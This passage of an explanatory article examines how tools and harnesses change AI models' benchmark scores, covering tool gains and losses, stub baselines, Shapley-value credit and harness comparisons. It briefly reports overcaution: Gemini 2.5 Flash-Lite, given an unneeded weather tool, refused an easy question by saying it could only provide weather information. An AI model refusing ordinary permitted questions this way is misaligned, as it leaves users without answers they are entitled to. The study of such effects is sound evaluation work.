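The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens at the paper's estimate of 12 tokens per move. The ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, or about 12,276 tokens. The rule for choosing each move is simple, but one wrong move spoils the solution. If a model got each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 77% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle only about 36% of the time. A short program produces every move correctly for any number of disks.

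Srivastava and colleagues leave out puzzles whose shortest solution would exceed the model's maximum output, so the no-tool condition is hard but not impossible. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81% for GPT-5, 15.86% for GPT-5-mini and 43.95% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three. This suggests that GPT-5-nano depended on its tools far more than the other two did. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may lose less.

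TIDE-Bench also tested GPT-5, and code changed its score by less than one point on each of the three mathematics tests. On GSM8K and MATH it had little room to improve, since it already scored 94.8% and 98.4% without tools. On Omni-MATH it missed more than a third of the problems without tools, but code added only 0.8 points. Li and colleagues suggest that code helps only after the model has turned the problem into a correct procedure. Finding that procedure is often the difficult part of an olympiad problem, whereas the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi is well known and the difficulty lies in carrying it out.

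Training can also affect the gain. In TIDE-Bench, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on Omni-MATH when it could run code. Lin and Xu's Python-trained version of the same model beat the ordinary one by 15.4 points on their own set of Omni-MATH problems. The two studies used different problems and harnesses, and the training may have improved more than tool use. Even so, a small gain doesn't prove that a tool is useless, because the model may not have learned to use it.

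The same caution applies to GPT-5.4's losses. TIDE-Bench uses its own text markers to separate a model's reasoning from the results of its tool calls, and a model that learned a different calling protocol might do worse for that reason. The losses could also come from bad search results or poor judgement about when to search, and the paired scores alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

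### When a tool gets in the way

A tool gain is a net figure. Some answers that were wrong become right, and some that were right become wrong:

tool gain = share of items fixed − share of items broken

GPT-5.4 got 231 SimpleQA questions right without tools and 202 right with them, so it lost at least 29 right answers when it had tools. If it gained 60 right answers with tools, it lost 89. A tool gain near zero could likewise mean that the tool made no difference, or that the model gained and lost many right answers in equal numbers. Chance adds to both gains and losses, since a model may answer the same question differently on two attempts even if nothing else has changed.

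Tools can lower a score when a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one from a search. Suppose a model can give the year a bridge opened without searching, but it searches and finds a page that gives the year construction began. If it uses the year on the page, its answer becomes wrong. A model that would have answered incorrectly anyway loses nothing by using the page. This may be why GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which had the two highest scores on HotpotQA without tools, were the only systems that scored lower with them.

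Prior knowledge is only part of the explanation, however. Without tools, GPT-4o scored nearly as high as GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, which suggests similar prior knowledge, yet it still gained 30.8 points from search. How a model weighs search results must also matter, as must their relevance to the question.

Searching can also distract the model, because each search can add irrelevant text to the context along with the missing fact. HotpotQA questions need facts from several places, so the model has to pick out the relevant passages and connect them. Li and colleagues attribute the small average gain on HotpotQA to this extra work, compared with SimpleQA, where one fact is often enough.

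Search can also make a model less likely to say that a question has no answer. SQuAD v2 includes such questions, and the correct response is to say so. Li and colleagues suggest that retrieved passages interfere with this judgement. A search engine nearly always returns something, and a passage on the right subject may contain a name or date that looks like an answer. A model trained to search and then answer may be especially vulnerable, which would fit SearchR1's collapse on this test. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take separate scores for the answerable and unanswerable questions, not just overall accuracy. If it is right, most of the loss should be on the unanswerable ones.

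In mathematics, the risk is that a program runs without error but solves the wrong problem, as in the cliff railway example. Qwen3-32B's score on MATH fell from 96.8% to 88.0% when it could run code. It was already solving nearly all of these problems in text, so using code could introduce far more errors than it could correct.

Lin and Xu argue that a model with a tool can do everything the text-only model can, since it can always choose not to call the tool. In practice, the model has to recognise when not to call the tool, and ignore a bad result once it is in its context. If models did both reliably, losses like these would rarely be larger than chance would explain.

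### What the extra calls cost

Tool calls take time and usually add tokens. In a chain of calls, the cost can grow faster than the number of calls, because the harness resends the whole conversation after each result. Suppose each of ten searches returns 2,000 tokens. The final context holds 20,000 tokens of search results, but the model has processed far more than that along the way:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 tokens

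Doubling the chain to 20 searches would raise the total to 420,000. Providers reduce the expense by caching already processed text, and Anthropic's cost estimates for Humanity's Last Exam account for this. The harness can also shorten or remove old results, at the risk of losing something the model needs later.

Tools do not always raise scores most where they add the most tokens. In TIDE-Bench, HotpotQA had the largest increase in tokens but only a modest average gain, while SimpleQA had the largest gain with a moderate increase in tokens. On MATH and Omni-MATH, tools reduced the number of tokens, probably because a short program replaced a long written calculation. Accuracy on these two did not improve on average, but a user who cares about price might accept a small loss in accuracy for shorter responses.

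Li and colleagues measure tool efficiency by dividing the quality of each answer by the number of tool calls the system made, then averaging over the items on which it called a tool. If answers are marked right or wrong, a correct answer counts as 1 after one call and 0.25 after four, and a wrong answer counts as 0.

This measure penalises needless searching, but it leaves out items on which the system made no calls. For example, one system might search once for each of 100 questions and get 60 right, for an efficiency of 0.60. Another might answer 80 easy questions correctly from memory, then search twice for each of the other 20 and get 10 right, for an efficiency of 0.25. The second system has the lower efficiency even though it answered more questions correctly (90 against 60) and made fewer calls (40 against 100). A buyer comparing the two would learn more from total accuracy and total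 cost.

A tool can also save money by replacing more expensive work. On Chartography, Anthropic found that letting Claude crop and analyse images with code could be significantly more cost-effective than having it think for longer. A run without tools may therefore cost more and still score lower. Anthropic measured performance with and without the tools at several levels of reasoning effort, so readers can compare scores at a similar cost as well as at the maximum setting.

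## How can credit be divided between the model and its tools?

A tool gain combines the tools' contribution with the effects of everything else that changes between the two runs. To offer a tool, a harness has to describe it in the prompt, usually with instructions about when to call it. The model then has to follow a calling protocol, and it may approach the question differently from the start.

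### A tool can change answers without running

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, tested what happens when a model has a tool it does not need. They wrote 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, across ten subjects. Six models answered each question without tools, and again with a tool that was related to the subject but could not supply the answer.

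Across the six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Even if every call led to a wrong answer, about 68 of the 76 points it lost came from trials without a call. In one case, the model correctly identified an anemometer without tools but, with a weather tool available, replied that it could only provide weather information.

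Other models' scores barely changed, with GPT-OSS 20B losing about one point and Grok 4.1 Fast losing none. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the system prompt raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%. The experiment shows that a tool gain can be very negative even when the model hardly ever calls the tool. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better.

### Four runs instead of two

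*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "factorized intervention framework" to separate these effects. The method is to add the parts of tool use one at a time and test the model after each addition. The table shows results for the four main conditions, using Qwen3-4B on the school word problems of GSM8K. The model's only tool was a calculator.

| Condition | What the model gets | Accuracy (%) |
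|---|---|---|
| CoT | An ordinary prompt to reason step by step | 85.44 |
| FCStyle | A prompt in the format of a tool-using agent, but no tools | 84.84 |
| NoopTool | The full calling protocol, with a stub that returns nothing useful | 30.64 |
| Full | The full calling protocol, with a working calculator | 52.08 |

The test used 500 problems, each in its original form and in four versions with added distractors, which are sentences that sound relevant but do not help. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. A distractor might mention somebody else who sold clips last summer. The scores are averages across all five versions.

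Subtracting each score from the next gives three effects, in percentage points:

- style effect = Acc(FCStyle) − Acc(CoT) = −0.60
- protocol effect = Acc(NoopTool) − Acc(FCStyle) = −54.20
- execution effect = Acc(Full) − Acc(NoopTool) = +21.44

Together they make up the whole tool gain:

Acc(Full) − Acc(CoT) = style effect + protocol effect + execution effect = −33.36

On this reading, the agent-style format barely lowered Qwen3-4B's score, the calling protocol lowered it by 54.20 points, or more than half of all the problems, and the working calculator recovered only about two-fifths of that loss. The identity holds for any four scores because the two middle ones cancel, so it does not establish that the protocol caused the 54.20-point drop.

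The pattern on HotpotQA is much milder:

| Test | Model | Style | Protocol | Execution | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | −2.5 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

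Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tasks. One disrupted step can spoil a whole calculation, whereas a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or memory. Another, simpler reason for the small execution effects is that all four conditions gave the model the same passages, so the search tool could only look through text already in its context. These results are therefore a poor guide to search on the live web. The marking on HotpotQA also differed between models. Qwen3-4B needed an exact match, while the other two could give a longer answer containing the right phrase.

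### What the oracle conditions add

To locate the losses more precisely, Zhang and colleagues ran oracle conditions, in which they replaced one part of the system with a perfect version. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.08% to 89.20% when the calculator returned the correct final answer regardless of the model's input. Removing distractors from the evidence raised accuracy only to 52.48%. They conclude that calculation and tool handling limit the agent far more than distractors do.

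The scores on the original problems support the claim about distractors. Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% on those problems without tools and 51.2% with the calculator, a wider gap than the average over all five versions. The evidence about calculation is weaker, because an oracle that returns the final answer also removes the need to plan the solution.

The oracle may also confuse a model. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.24% when the calculator returned the problem's final answer, compared with 90.72% without tools. This is likely because a model working in steps might enter 48 ÷ 2, get back the final answer of 72, and then add 48 to it. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1-mini made the most calls, 2.15 per problem, on the versions that repeated the evidence in other words, and its accuracy with the oracle was lowest there, at 76.4%.

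### Could the model have solved those items anyway?

A positive execution effect does not mean that the tool added anything the model lacked. Qwen3-4B got 673 GSM8K items right with the working calculator that it had got wrong with the stub. It had already solved 603 of them in the no-tool condition. Zhang and colleagues call this share the capability overlap:

capability overlap = 603 / 673 = 89.6%

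Only the other 70 of the test's 2,500 items (2.8%) needed the calculator in this sense. The calculator mostly restored accuracy lost in the stub condition, which explains how the execution effect could be large while the overall tool gain was negative.

However, the 89.6% is only slightly higher than the overlap of about 85% expected from a random selection, since Qwen3-4B solved 85.44% of all the items without tools. The high figure mainly reflects how easy the problems were for the model. On HotpotQA, the overlap for the two stronger models was lower than a random selection would give. GPT-4.1-mini solved 87.06% of all items without tools, but only 56.1% of those that working tools rescued. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 84.15% and 67.2%. Tools seem to have helped these models most on items they found hard, although the 56.1% and 67.2% are each based on fewer than 60 rescued items.

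Some tasks leave almost no room for overlap. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models part of a hidden logical formula and 32 examples of its output, and asked for the next term. The model has to work out and remove what the known terms contribute to each example, so the calculation grows with the number of known terms. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

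With 255 known terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol found the next term in 1 of 100 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in none. When they could run code, Sol succeeded in 44 of 46 completed attempts and Opus in 49 of 50. Four more Sol attempts ended in server errors, and counting them as failures gives it a success rate of 88%. Both models are far stronger than Qwen3-4B, yet they depended far more on the tool because the difficulty, as in the Tower of Hanoi, was in carrying out a long calculation.

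### How much depends on the stub?

The framework's weakest point is the NoopTool condition. The tool-using agent's prompt requires calculator calls for all arithmetic and includes the instruction "do NOT compute in your head". A model that follows the prompt and gets nothing useful back is worse off than one without a calculator. Its low score may come from following a bad instruction rather than from the effort of making calls.

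If the stub misleads the model, the protocol loss and the execution gain both look larger by the same amount. Suppose a different stub had returned a message saying that the calculator was out of order and that Qwen3-4B should work out the answer itself, and the model had then scored 60%. The protocol effect would have been −24.84 and the execution effect −7.92. The total would still be −33.36, but the working calculator would appear to lower the score.

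Two other experiments suggest that this problem is real. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools, then made it call a search tool on 200 questions it could answer from memory. They varied what the tool returned:

| Search result | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Working search | 85.5 |
| Nothing | 83.0 |
| A passage on another subject | 79.5 |
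| Garbled text | 78.0 |

An evaluator who used the empty result as the stub would report an execution effect of 2.5 points, while one who used garbled text would report 7.5 points for the same model and questions. The losses are far smaller than Qwen3-4B's, perhaps because this model learned during training to discard unhelpful results.

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on models that can crop and enlarge images. Qwen3-VL averaged 53.0% with no tool and 61.2% with a working one. Its score fell to 40.0% when the prompt described the tool but the harness blocked every call. The tool appears to add 21.2 points over the blocked condition, but only 8.2 over the no-tool condition. Ma, Zhang and colleagues reject the blocked condition as a baseline because using it would count recovery from an artificial handicap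 as a benefit of the tool.

Evaluators could run several stubs, including one that returns an explicit message that the tool is unavailable, and report the range of protocol effects. If the effect varies greatly between stubs, no single estimate is very reliable.

The harness can also change how much accuracy the model loses to the tool-calling protocol. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to send the model back for another calculation when it seemed to be stopping too soon. Together with prompts to reflect on each result, the classifier raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.64% to 74.88% on a held-out half of the GSM8K questions. The model and calculator were the same, so at least some of the loss was avoidable.

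The choice of models and tools also limits the results. GPT-4.1-mini and the Qwen3 models date from 2025, and a calculator adds little for a model that can already do school arithmetic. In the Full condition, the three models averaged 1.05 to 1.51 calls per item, so most runs contained no real chain. The experiment's method can separate the effects of tool use, but its percentages do not apply to current models making long chains of calls.

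### Dividing the gain without a stub

Ma and colleagues offer another method that needs only the two ordinary runs and a record of when the model called the tool. They take the items that tools fixed and the items that tools broke, and split each group by whether the model made a call:

tool gain = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

Call gain is the share of items fixed when the model called the tool, and call harm is the share broken. Schema gain and schema harm are the same measures for items where the tool was available but the model did not call it. A schema is the tool's description in the prompt. In the experiment with unneeded tools, at least 68 points of Flash-Lite's loss would count as schema harm.

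This method avoids a misleading stub, but it doesn't prove what caused the result. For example, the model may answer correctly after a call that contributed nothing. The split is most useful for choosing what to fix. A large call harm is a reason to look at the tool's results and how the model uses them, while a large schema harm is a reason to rewrite the prompt.

### When several tools work together

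Most current systems have more than one tool, so credit also has to be divided among the tools. Suppose that search alone adds 4 points to a model's score, code alone adds 6, and the two together add 18. This pattern is plausible because many questions might require the model to find a table of data online and then run a calculation on it.

The credit each tool gets depends on which one the evaluator adds first:

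| Order | Credit to search | Credit to code |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then code | 4 | 14 |
| Code, then search | 12 | 6 |
| Average | 8 | 10 |

The part of the gain that appears only when both tools are present is the interaction:

interaction = 18 − 4 − 6 = 8 points

Removing one tool at a time can give the tools too much credit or too little. Taking search out of the full system lowers the score by 12 points and taking code out lowers it by 14. These add up to 26, more than the total gain of 18, because the sum counts the interaction between the tools twice. If two tools do the same job, the sum can be too small. Two search engines might each add 10 points alone but only 11 together. Removing either would then lower the score by only 1 point, so both would look nearly useless.

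The averages in the table are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players. To calculate one, an evaluator takes every order in which the tools could join the system, notes how much the score changes when a given tool joins, and averages those changes. For two tools, this gives each tool its gain alone plus half of the interaction:

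- search: 4 + 8/2 = 8
- code: 6 + 8/2 = 10

Shapley values always add up to the total gain. Tools that add the same amount to every combination get equal credit, and a tool that never changes the score gets none. These rules are sensible, but splitting the interaction equally is still a convention. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for search in this system needs to know that the score would fall by 12 points without it, not that its Shapley value is 8. The method also needs a score for every combination of tools, and the number of combinations doubles with each tool added.

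### Shapley values in published work

An early application of the method to agents built on language models, *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), divides credit among modules for planning, reasoning and action. On algebra tasks, the Shapley values correlated fairly well (0.67 to 0.81) with another language model's ratings of the same modules, but both methods could still be wrong about what caused a correct answer.

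*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) ran all 32 combinations of five components on Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 questions from each test. The table gives each component's Shapley value on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Instructions for structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection after each step | +0.004 | +0.065 |
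| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Tool use has the largest value on both tests, but Liu warns that this component also included the command for submitting an answer. On GSM8K, the five values add up to 0.240, the full agent's score, so the model must have scored zero with no components. Kumar and colleagues report 91.6% on GSM8K without tools for Qwen2.5-7B, a different model of similar size. The zero seems more likely to reflect the lack of a way to submit answers than an inability to do the sums. The +0.194 for tool use therefore does not measure what the tools themselves contributed.

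The effect of a component also varies widely between combinations, which the averages don't show. On HotpotQA, the instructions for structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when the agent had only tools but raised it by 0.094 when the agent also had planning and reflection. Liu acknowledges that individual reversals like this could be noise, since there were only 100 questions. Model size also seems to matter. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.072 but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's by the same amount. On Claude Haiku 4.5, tools alone did about as well as all five components. A component's Shapley value therefore applies to one particular system and may not hold if the model changes.

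Other work applies the method to individual tools. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs an agent with different subsets of its tools and measures how closely each response resembles the one it gives with all of them. For a simple sum, the calculator got most of the credit, as expected. Sampling the subsets reduced the number of runs for eight tools from 256 to about 130. But the measure doesn't account for whether a response is correct. If search leads the agent to a wrong answer, and removing search changes that answer, search still gets high credit. Horovicz notes that the method does not measure how tools work together or the order in which the agent calls them.

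### Dividing credit along a chain

Shapley values for tools treat ten searches as one contribution, even if only one found anything useful. Kumar and colleagues instead give credit to each step. They train a second part of the model, called a critic, to estimate the chance of a correct final answer at each point in a run. A step's credit is the change in that estimate.

For example, suppose the estimate starts at 30%. A good search raises it to 70%, but the model then leaves the key fact out of its notes and the estimate falls to 50%. If the final answer is still right, the credits are +40, −20 and +50 points. They add up to 70, the difference between the initial 30% and the final 100%.

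The result depends on the critic's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues checked 86 cases in which a search found the needed fact and the model then lost it. The critic's estimate should have fallen in all of them, but it fell in 62. Errors at this rate may matter little in training, which averages over many runs, but they make the method unreliable for judging a single step.

### What removing a tool can miss

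All of these methods compare a system with a version that lacks some part, and assume that the missing part accounts for the difference in performance. This assumption may not hold for a model trained to use tools, because its no-tool score may understate what it could have learned to do without them.

The evidence so far suggests that training a model with tools can have little effect on how well it performs without them. Ma and colleagues trained copies of two models with and without an image tool, then tested them all without it. The copies of Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% after training with the tool and 64.4% after training without it. For Qwen3-VL, the scores were 68.1% and 67.8%. Kumar and colleagues also found almost no change in their models' scores on general tests without tools. But both studies added a fairly short period of tool training to small models that were already capable. They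 do not show how much longer tool training would affect a leading model, and an outside evaluator cannot train a second copy to find out.

A tool can also affect a model's score after the model stops using it. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a model that used an image tool early in training and later stopped calling it, but still scored about 1.1 points higher than a model that never had access to the tool. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but the paper suggests that early experience with the tool helped the model learn to reason better without it. If so, part of the tool's contribution is now in the model's weights, and a test without tools would measure that part as the model's own ability.

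Removing tools to measure their contribution can itself affect the result, because it can also change the prompt. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), deleting the tool descriptions and related instructions lowered average accuracy in three of four comparisons with one harness, ZeroClaw, but raised it in three of four with another, OpenCode. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, the model Kimi in OpenCode went from 104 correct attempts out of 120 with tools to 116 without them. However, it solved every problem at least once with tools, and failed every attempt at one problem without them. Whether the tools helped therefore depends on whether the evaluator values consistency or the number of problems solved at least once.

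### Credit that belongs to both

Some credit cannot be divided between a model and its tools. Suppose a model scores 60% alone and 70% with an interpreter, and the interpreter scores zero without a model to write programs. The tool gain credits the interpreter with all 10 extra points. Shapley values, which treat the model and interpreter as two players, give the interpreter 5 points and the model 65. Both calculations are correct, and no further experiment could show which split is the true one.

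On the logical formula task, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0% without code and 98% with it. Under the tool gain measure, code execution gets credit for all 98 points, even though Opus had to work out the method and write the program. Koplow and colleagues also let much smaller models run code, and those without a long reasoning phase still became less accurate as the formulas grew. The interpreter made success possible, but a model's gain from it depended on the programs the model could write.

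## How much of a result comes from the harness?

Most experiments on dividing credit kept one harness and changed the tools inside it. Changing the harness while keeping the same model can also change a score, because the harness controls what the model reads before each step and when a run ends. Estimates of the effect range from almost nothing to nearly 48 percentage points, partly because researchers compared very different harnesses and partly because few repeated their runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

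### What a harness changes during a run

A harness gives the model a system prompt and tool descriptions before the question. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that this text takes up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. It takes up 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding harnesses, counts no tools in Aider and 35 in SWE-agent.

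Harnesses also differ in how they handle a full context. Claude Code and OpenCode compact older parts of the conversation, while mini-SWE-agent keeps everything and stops when there is no room left. In one of Liu and Han's runs, which tested Qwen3.8-27B on 45 hard software repairs, 11 attempts ended this way. Most were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so the lack of compaction lowered its score only slightly.

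A small difference in retries had a larger effect. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On a larger set of 445 repairs, 34 of OpenCode's attempts with Qwen3.8-27B ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed. OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other harnesses. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher length limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This fits their explanation that the cutoffs lowered OpenCode's score, although a rise of this size could be chance.

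Stopping rules affect how a model fails. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses. In Goose, 35 of the 100 runs ended because the model got stuck and stopped. In OpenHands-SDK, only 4 ended that way, but 14 ended with a wrong solution and 12 ran out of turns. OpenCode had no turn limit, so long runs ran out of time instead.

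The last major setting is sampling. Models choose each token partly at random, and a harness can adjust how random the choice is or leave it to the provider. It can also collect several answers and keep the most common one. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent. A majority vote of three is then right more often:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

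The harness has added almost five points, at three times the cost, with no change to the model or its tools.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Comparing harnesses requires results for the same models on the same tasks, which were scarce until recently. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) uses nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. It reports that earlier researchers had run only two of the nine with the same harness on four or more of the models chosen for the new study. For the other seven, published scores mixed differences between models with differences between harnesses.

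Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models across these benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On one benchmark, they ran Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Opus 4.1, which they estimated would cost about $20,000 to test. Most benchmarks had a harness designed for that type of task. On some, the models also ran in a generalist harness, which had the same prompts and tools across benchmarks.

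The task-specific harness scored higher than the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where models reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of software repairs. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On the web-navigation benchmark Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so testing in only one of them would have favoured one company. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified Mini differed by as much as 48 points between harnesses on this leaderboard.

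Some of the differences were plain errors. One customer-service harness included real benchmark questions among its worked examples, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded its results. In another case, a benchmark required models to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, but the harness required them to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the scoring program counted the explanation as an answer.

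### Do harnesses explain more than models?

In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the leaderboard, which by then covered 18 models. In the most extreme cases, a task-specific harness reached the same accuracy as the generalist one for about a hundredth of the cost. This estimate compares the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy with each harness, which may involve different models.

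Rankings also changed. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, Gundlach and colleagues compared the order of models in two harnesses using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. They found a τ of 0.17. The chance that any two models keep their order is then:

(1 + τ) / 2 = 58.5%

That is only slightly better than a coin toss. Rankings changed much less on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. When models have similar scores, chance alone will reorder some of them, so a low τ is not entirely due to the harness.

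Their most striking finding is that harnesses explained more of the variation in performance than models did. Gundlach and colleagues began with a regression that predicts accuracy from price and benchmark:

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = constant + b × ln(price) + benchmark effect

The left side of the regression stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. The regression explained about half of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding a separate effect for each harness to the original regression raised the R² by more than adding one for each model did.

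Most of these harnesses appear on only one benchmark, which weakens the comparison. The effect for CORE-Agent, for example, reflects only how well that harness does on CORE-Bench, while a model's effect is a single number that has to fit every benchmark the model ran on. That number cannot show that a model is good at coding and poor at browsing, so the comparison favors the harnesses. Controlling for price may also hide part of the difference between models, since stronger models often cost more.

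Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reached the opposite conclusion with a more balanced design. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both a common harness, Terminus-2, and its developer's own harness, with three attempts per task. After adjusting for the benchmark, the gap between best and worst was 45.1 points for models and 8.7 points for harnesses.

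Differences in what was compared help reconcile the two results. Shi and colleagues included models as weak as GPT-5 nano, which widens the range of scores across models, and all four of their harnesses were general-purpose. Much of the leaderboard data instead compares a specialist harness with a generalist one. Averages also hide cases where a harness helps one model and hurts another. The results from Shi and colleagues are more relevant for choosing between leading models in well-built general harnesses, although the gap between two leading models is far smaller than 45 points.

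A better way to divide the variation is to run every model in every harness several times. *MedicalHarness* (2026) does this for medical tasks and splits the variation into four parts: model, harness, repeated runs, and the interaction, which is how much better some models do in some harnesses. It then calculates:

harness share = (harness variation + interaction) / total variation

Counting the interaction towards the harness is a choice, because it belongs equally to the model.

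### Is a new harness any different from a second run?

Liu and Han's main contribution is to use reruns as a yardstick. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On the 45 hard repairs, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. (All three figures are medians.)

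No harness consistently scored highest. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, even though one sends 20 times as much opening text as the other. Results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. In its first run on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, and a standard test on that run alone would have found the difference statistically significant. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

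The harness had a larger effect with some models. OpenCode trailed with Qwen3.8-27B, but on the 45 hard tasks it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A harness that helps one model may therefore not help another.

Costs varied more than scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3 to 4 times as much as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in accuracy. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. Some of the difference in tokens may come from how each harness counts them.

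These studies make it doubtful that a well-built coding harness usually adds many points. They provide less evidence about tasks that depend on web search, because Liu and Han ran everything offline.

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

GAIA does involve the web. Its questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 of them, with three attempts each, in three harnesses:

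- **ReAct** alternates between reasoning and tool calls.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater** has the model play three roles. It splits up the task, carries out the parts, and reviews the progress.
- **Planner-then-executor** has the model write a plan without tools, then follow it in a fresh conversation.

Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst harness on the 86 harder questions.

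| Model | All runs | Without runs hit by a software error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus had the largest gap, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Starace had predicted that harnesses would matter less for stronger models. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions once the affected runs were removed, but not on the harder ones.

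The 28-point gap for Opus depends on whether runs that failed because of a software error are counted as wrong or left out. These runs failed when Anthropic's page-fetching tool returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. The error mostly affected the two harnesses with planning, so counting the failed runs as wrong makes those harnesses look worse than they were. Leaving the runs out may make them look too good, because harder questions may need more page fetches and so fail more often. The true gap may lie between 14 and 28 points.

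A more serious problem is that the tools also differed between harnesses. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The clearest differences for Sonnet and Opus are between ReAct and the other two, which is where the tools differ. The comparison therefore shows that a model's whole setup can change its score a lot, but not that planning caused the improvement. Starace also switched off extended reasoning for every model, so the gaps may differ in normal use.

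A model's elicitation gap is the number of points it loses through weak elicitation. In an often-cited but now dated example, Pimpale and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Elicitation takes skilled labour, and evaluators rarely divide it equally among models. According to Starace, the evaluation organisation METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it evaluated and did less for the rest. METR treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds.

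### One code tool, two different outcomes

The harness also determines which tools the model can use. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) removed all the usual file and search tools from two coding agents, leaving only a tool for running code. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 software repairs, three times per setup.

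Success rates changed by less than three points. The table shows how much the restriction changed the cost compared with the cheaper of two alternatives, the agent's default tools or a command line without the editing tools.

| Task | Agent | Change in cost | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | Yes |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% | No |
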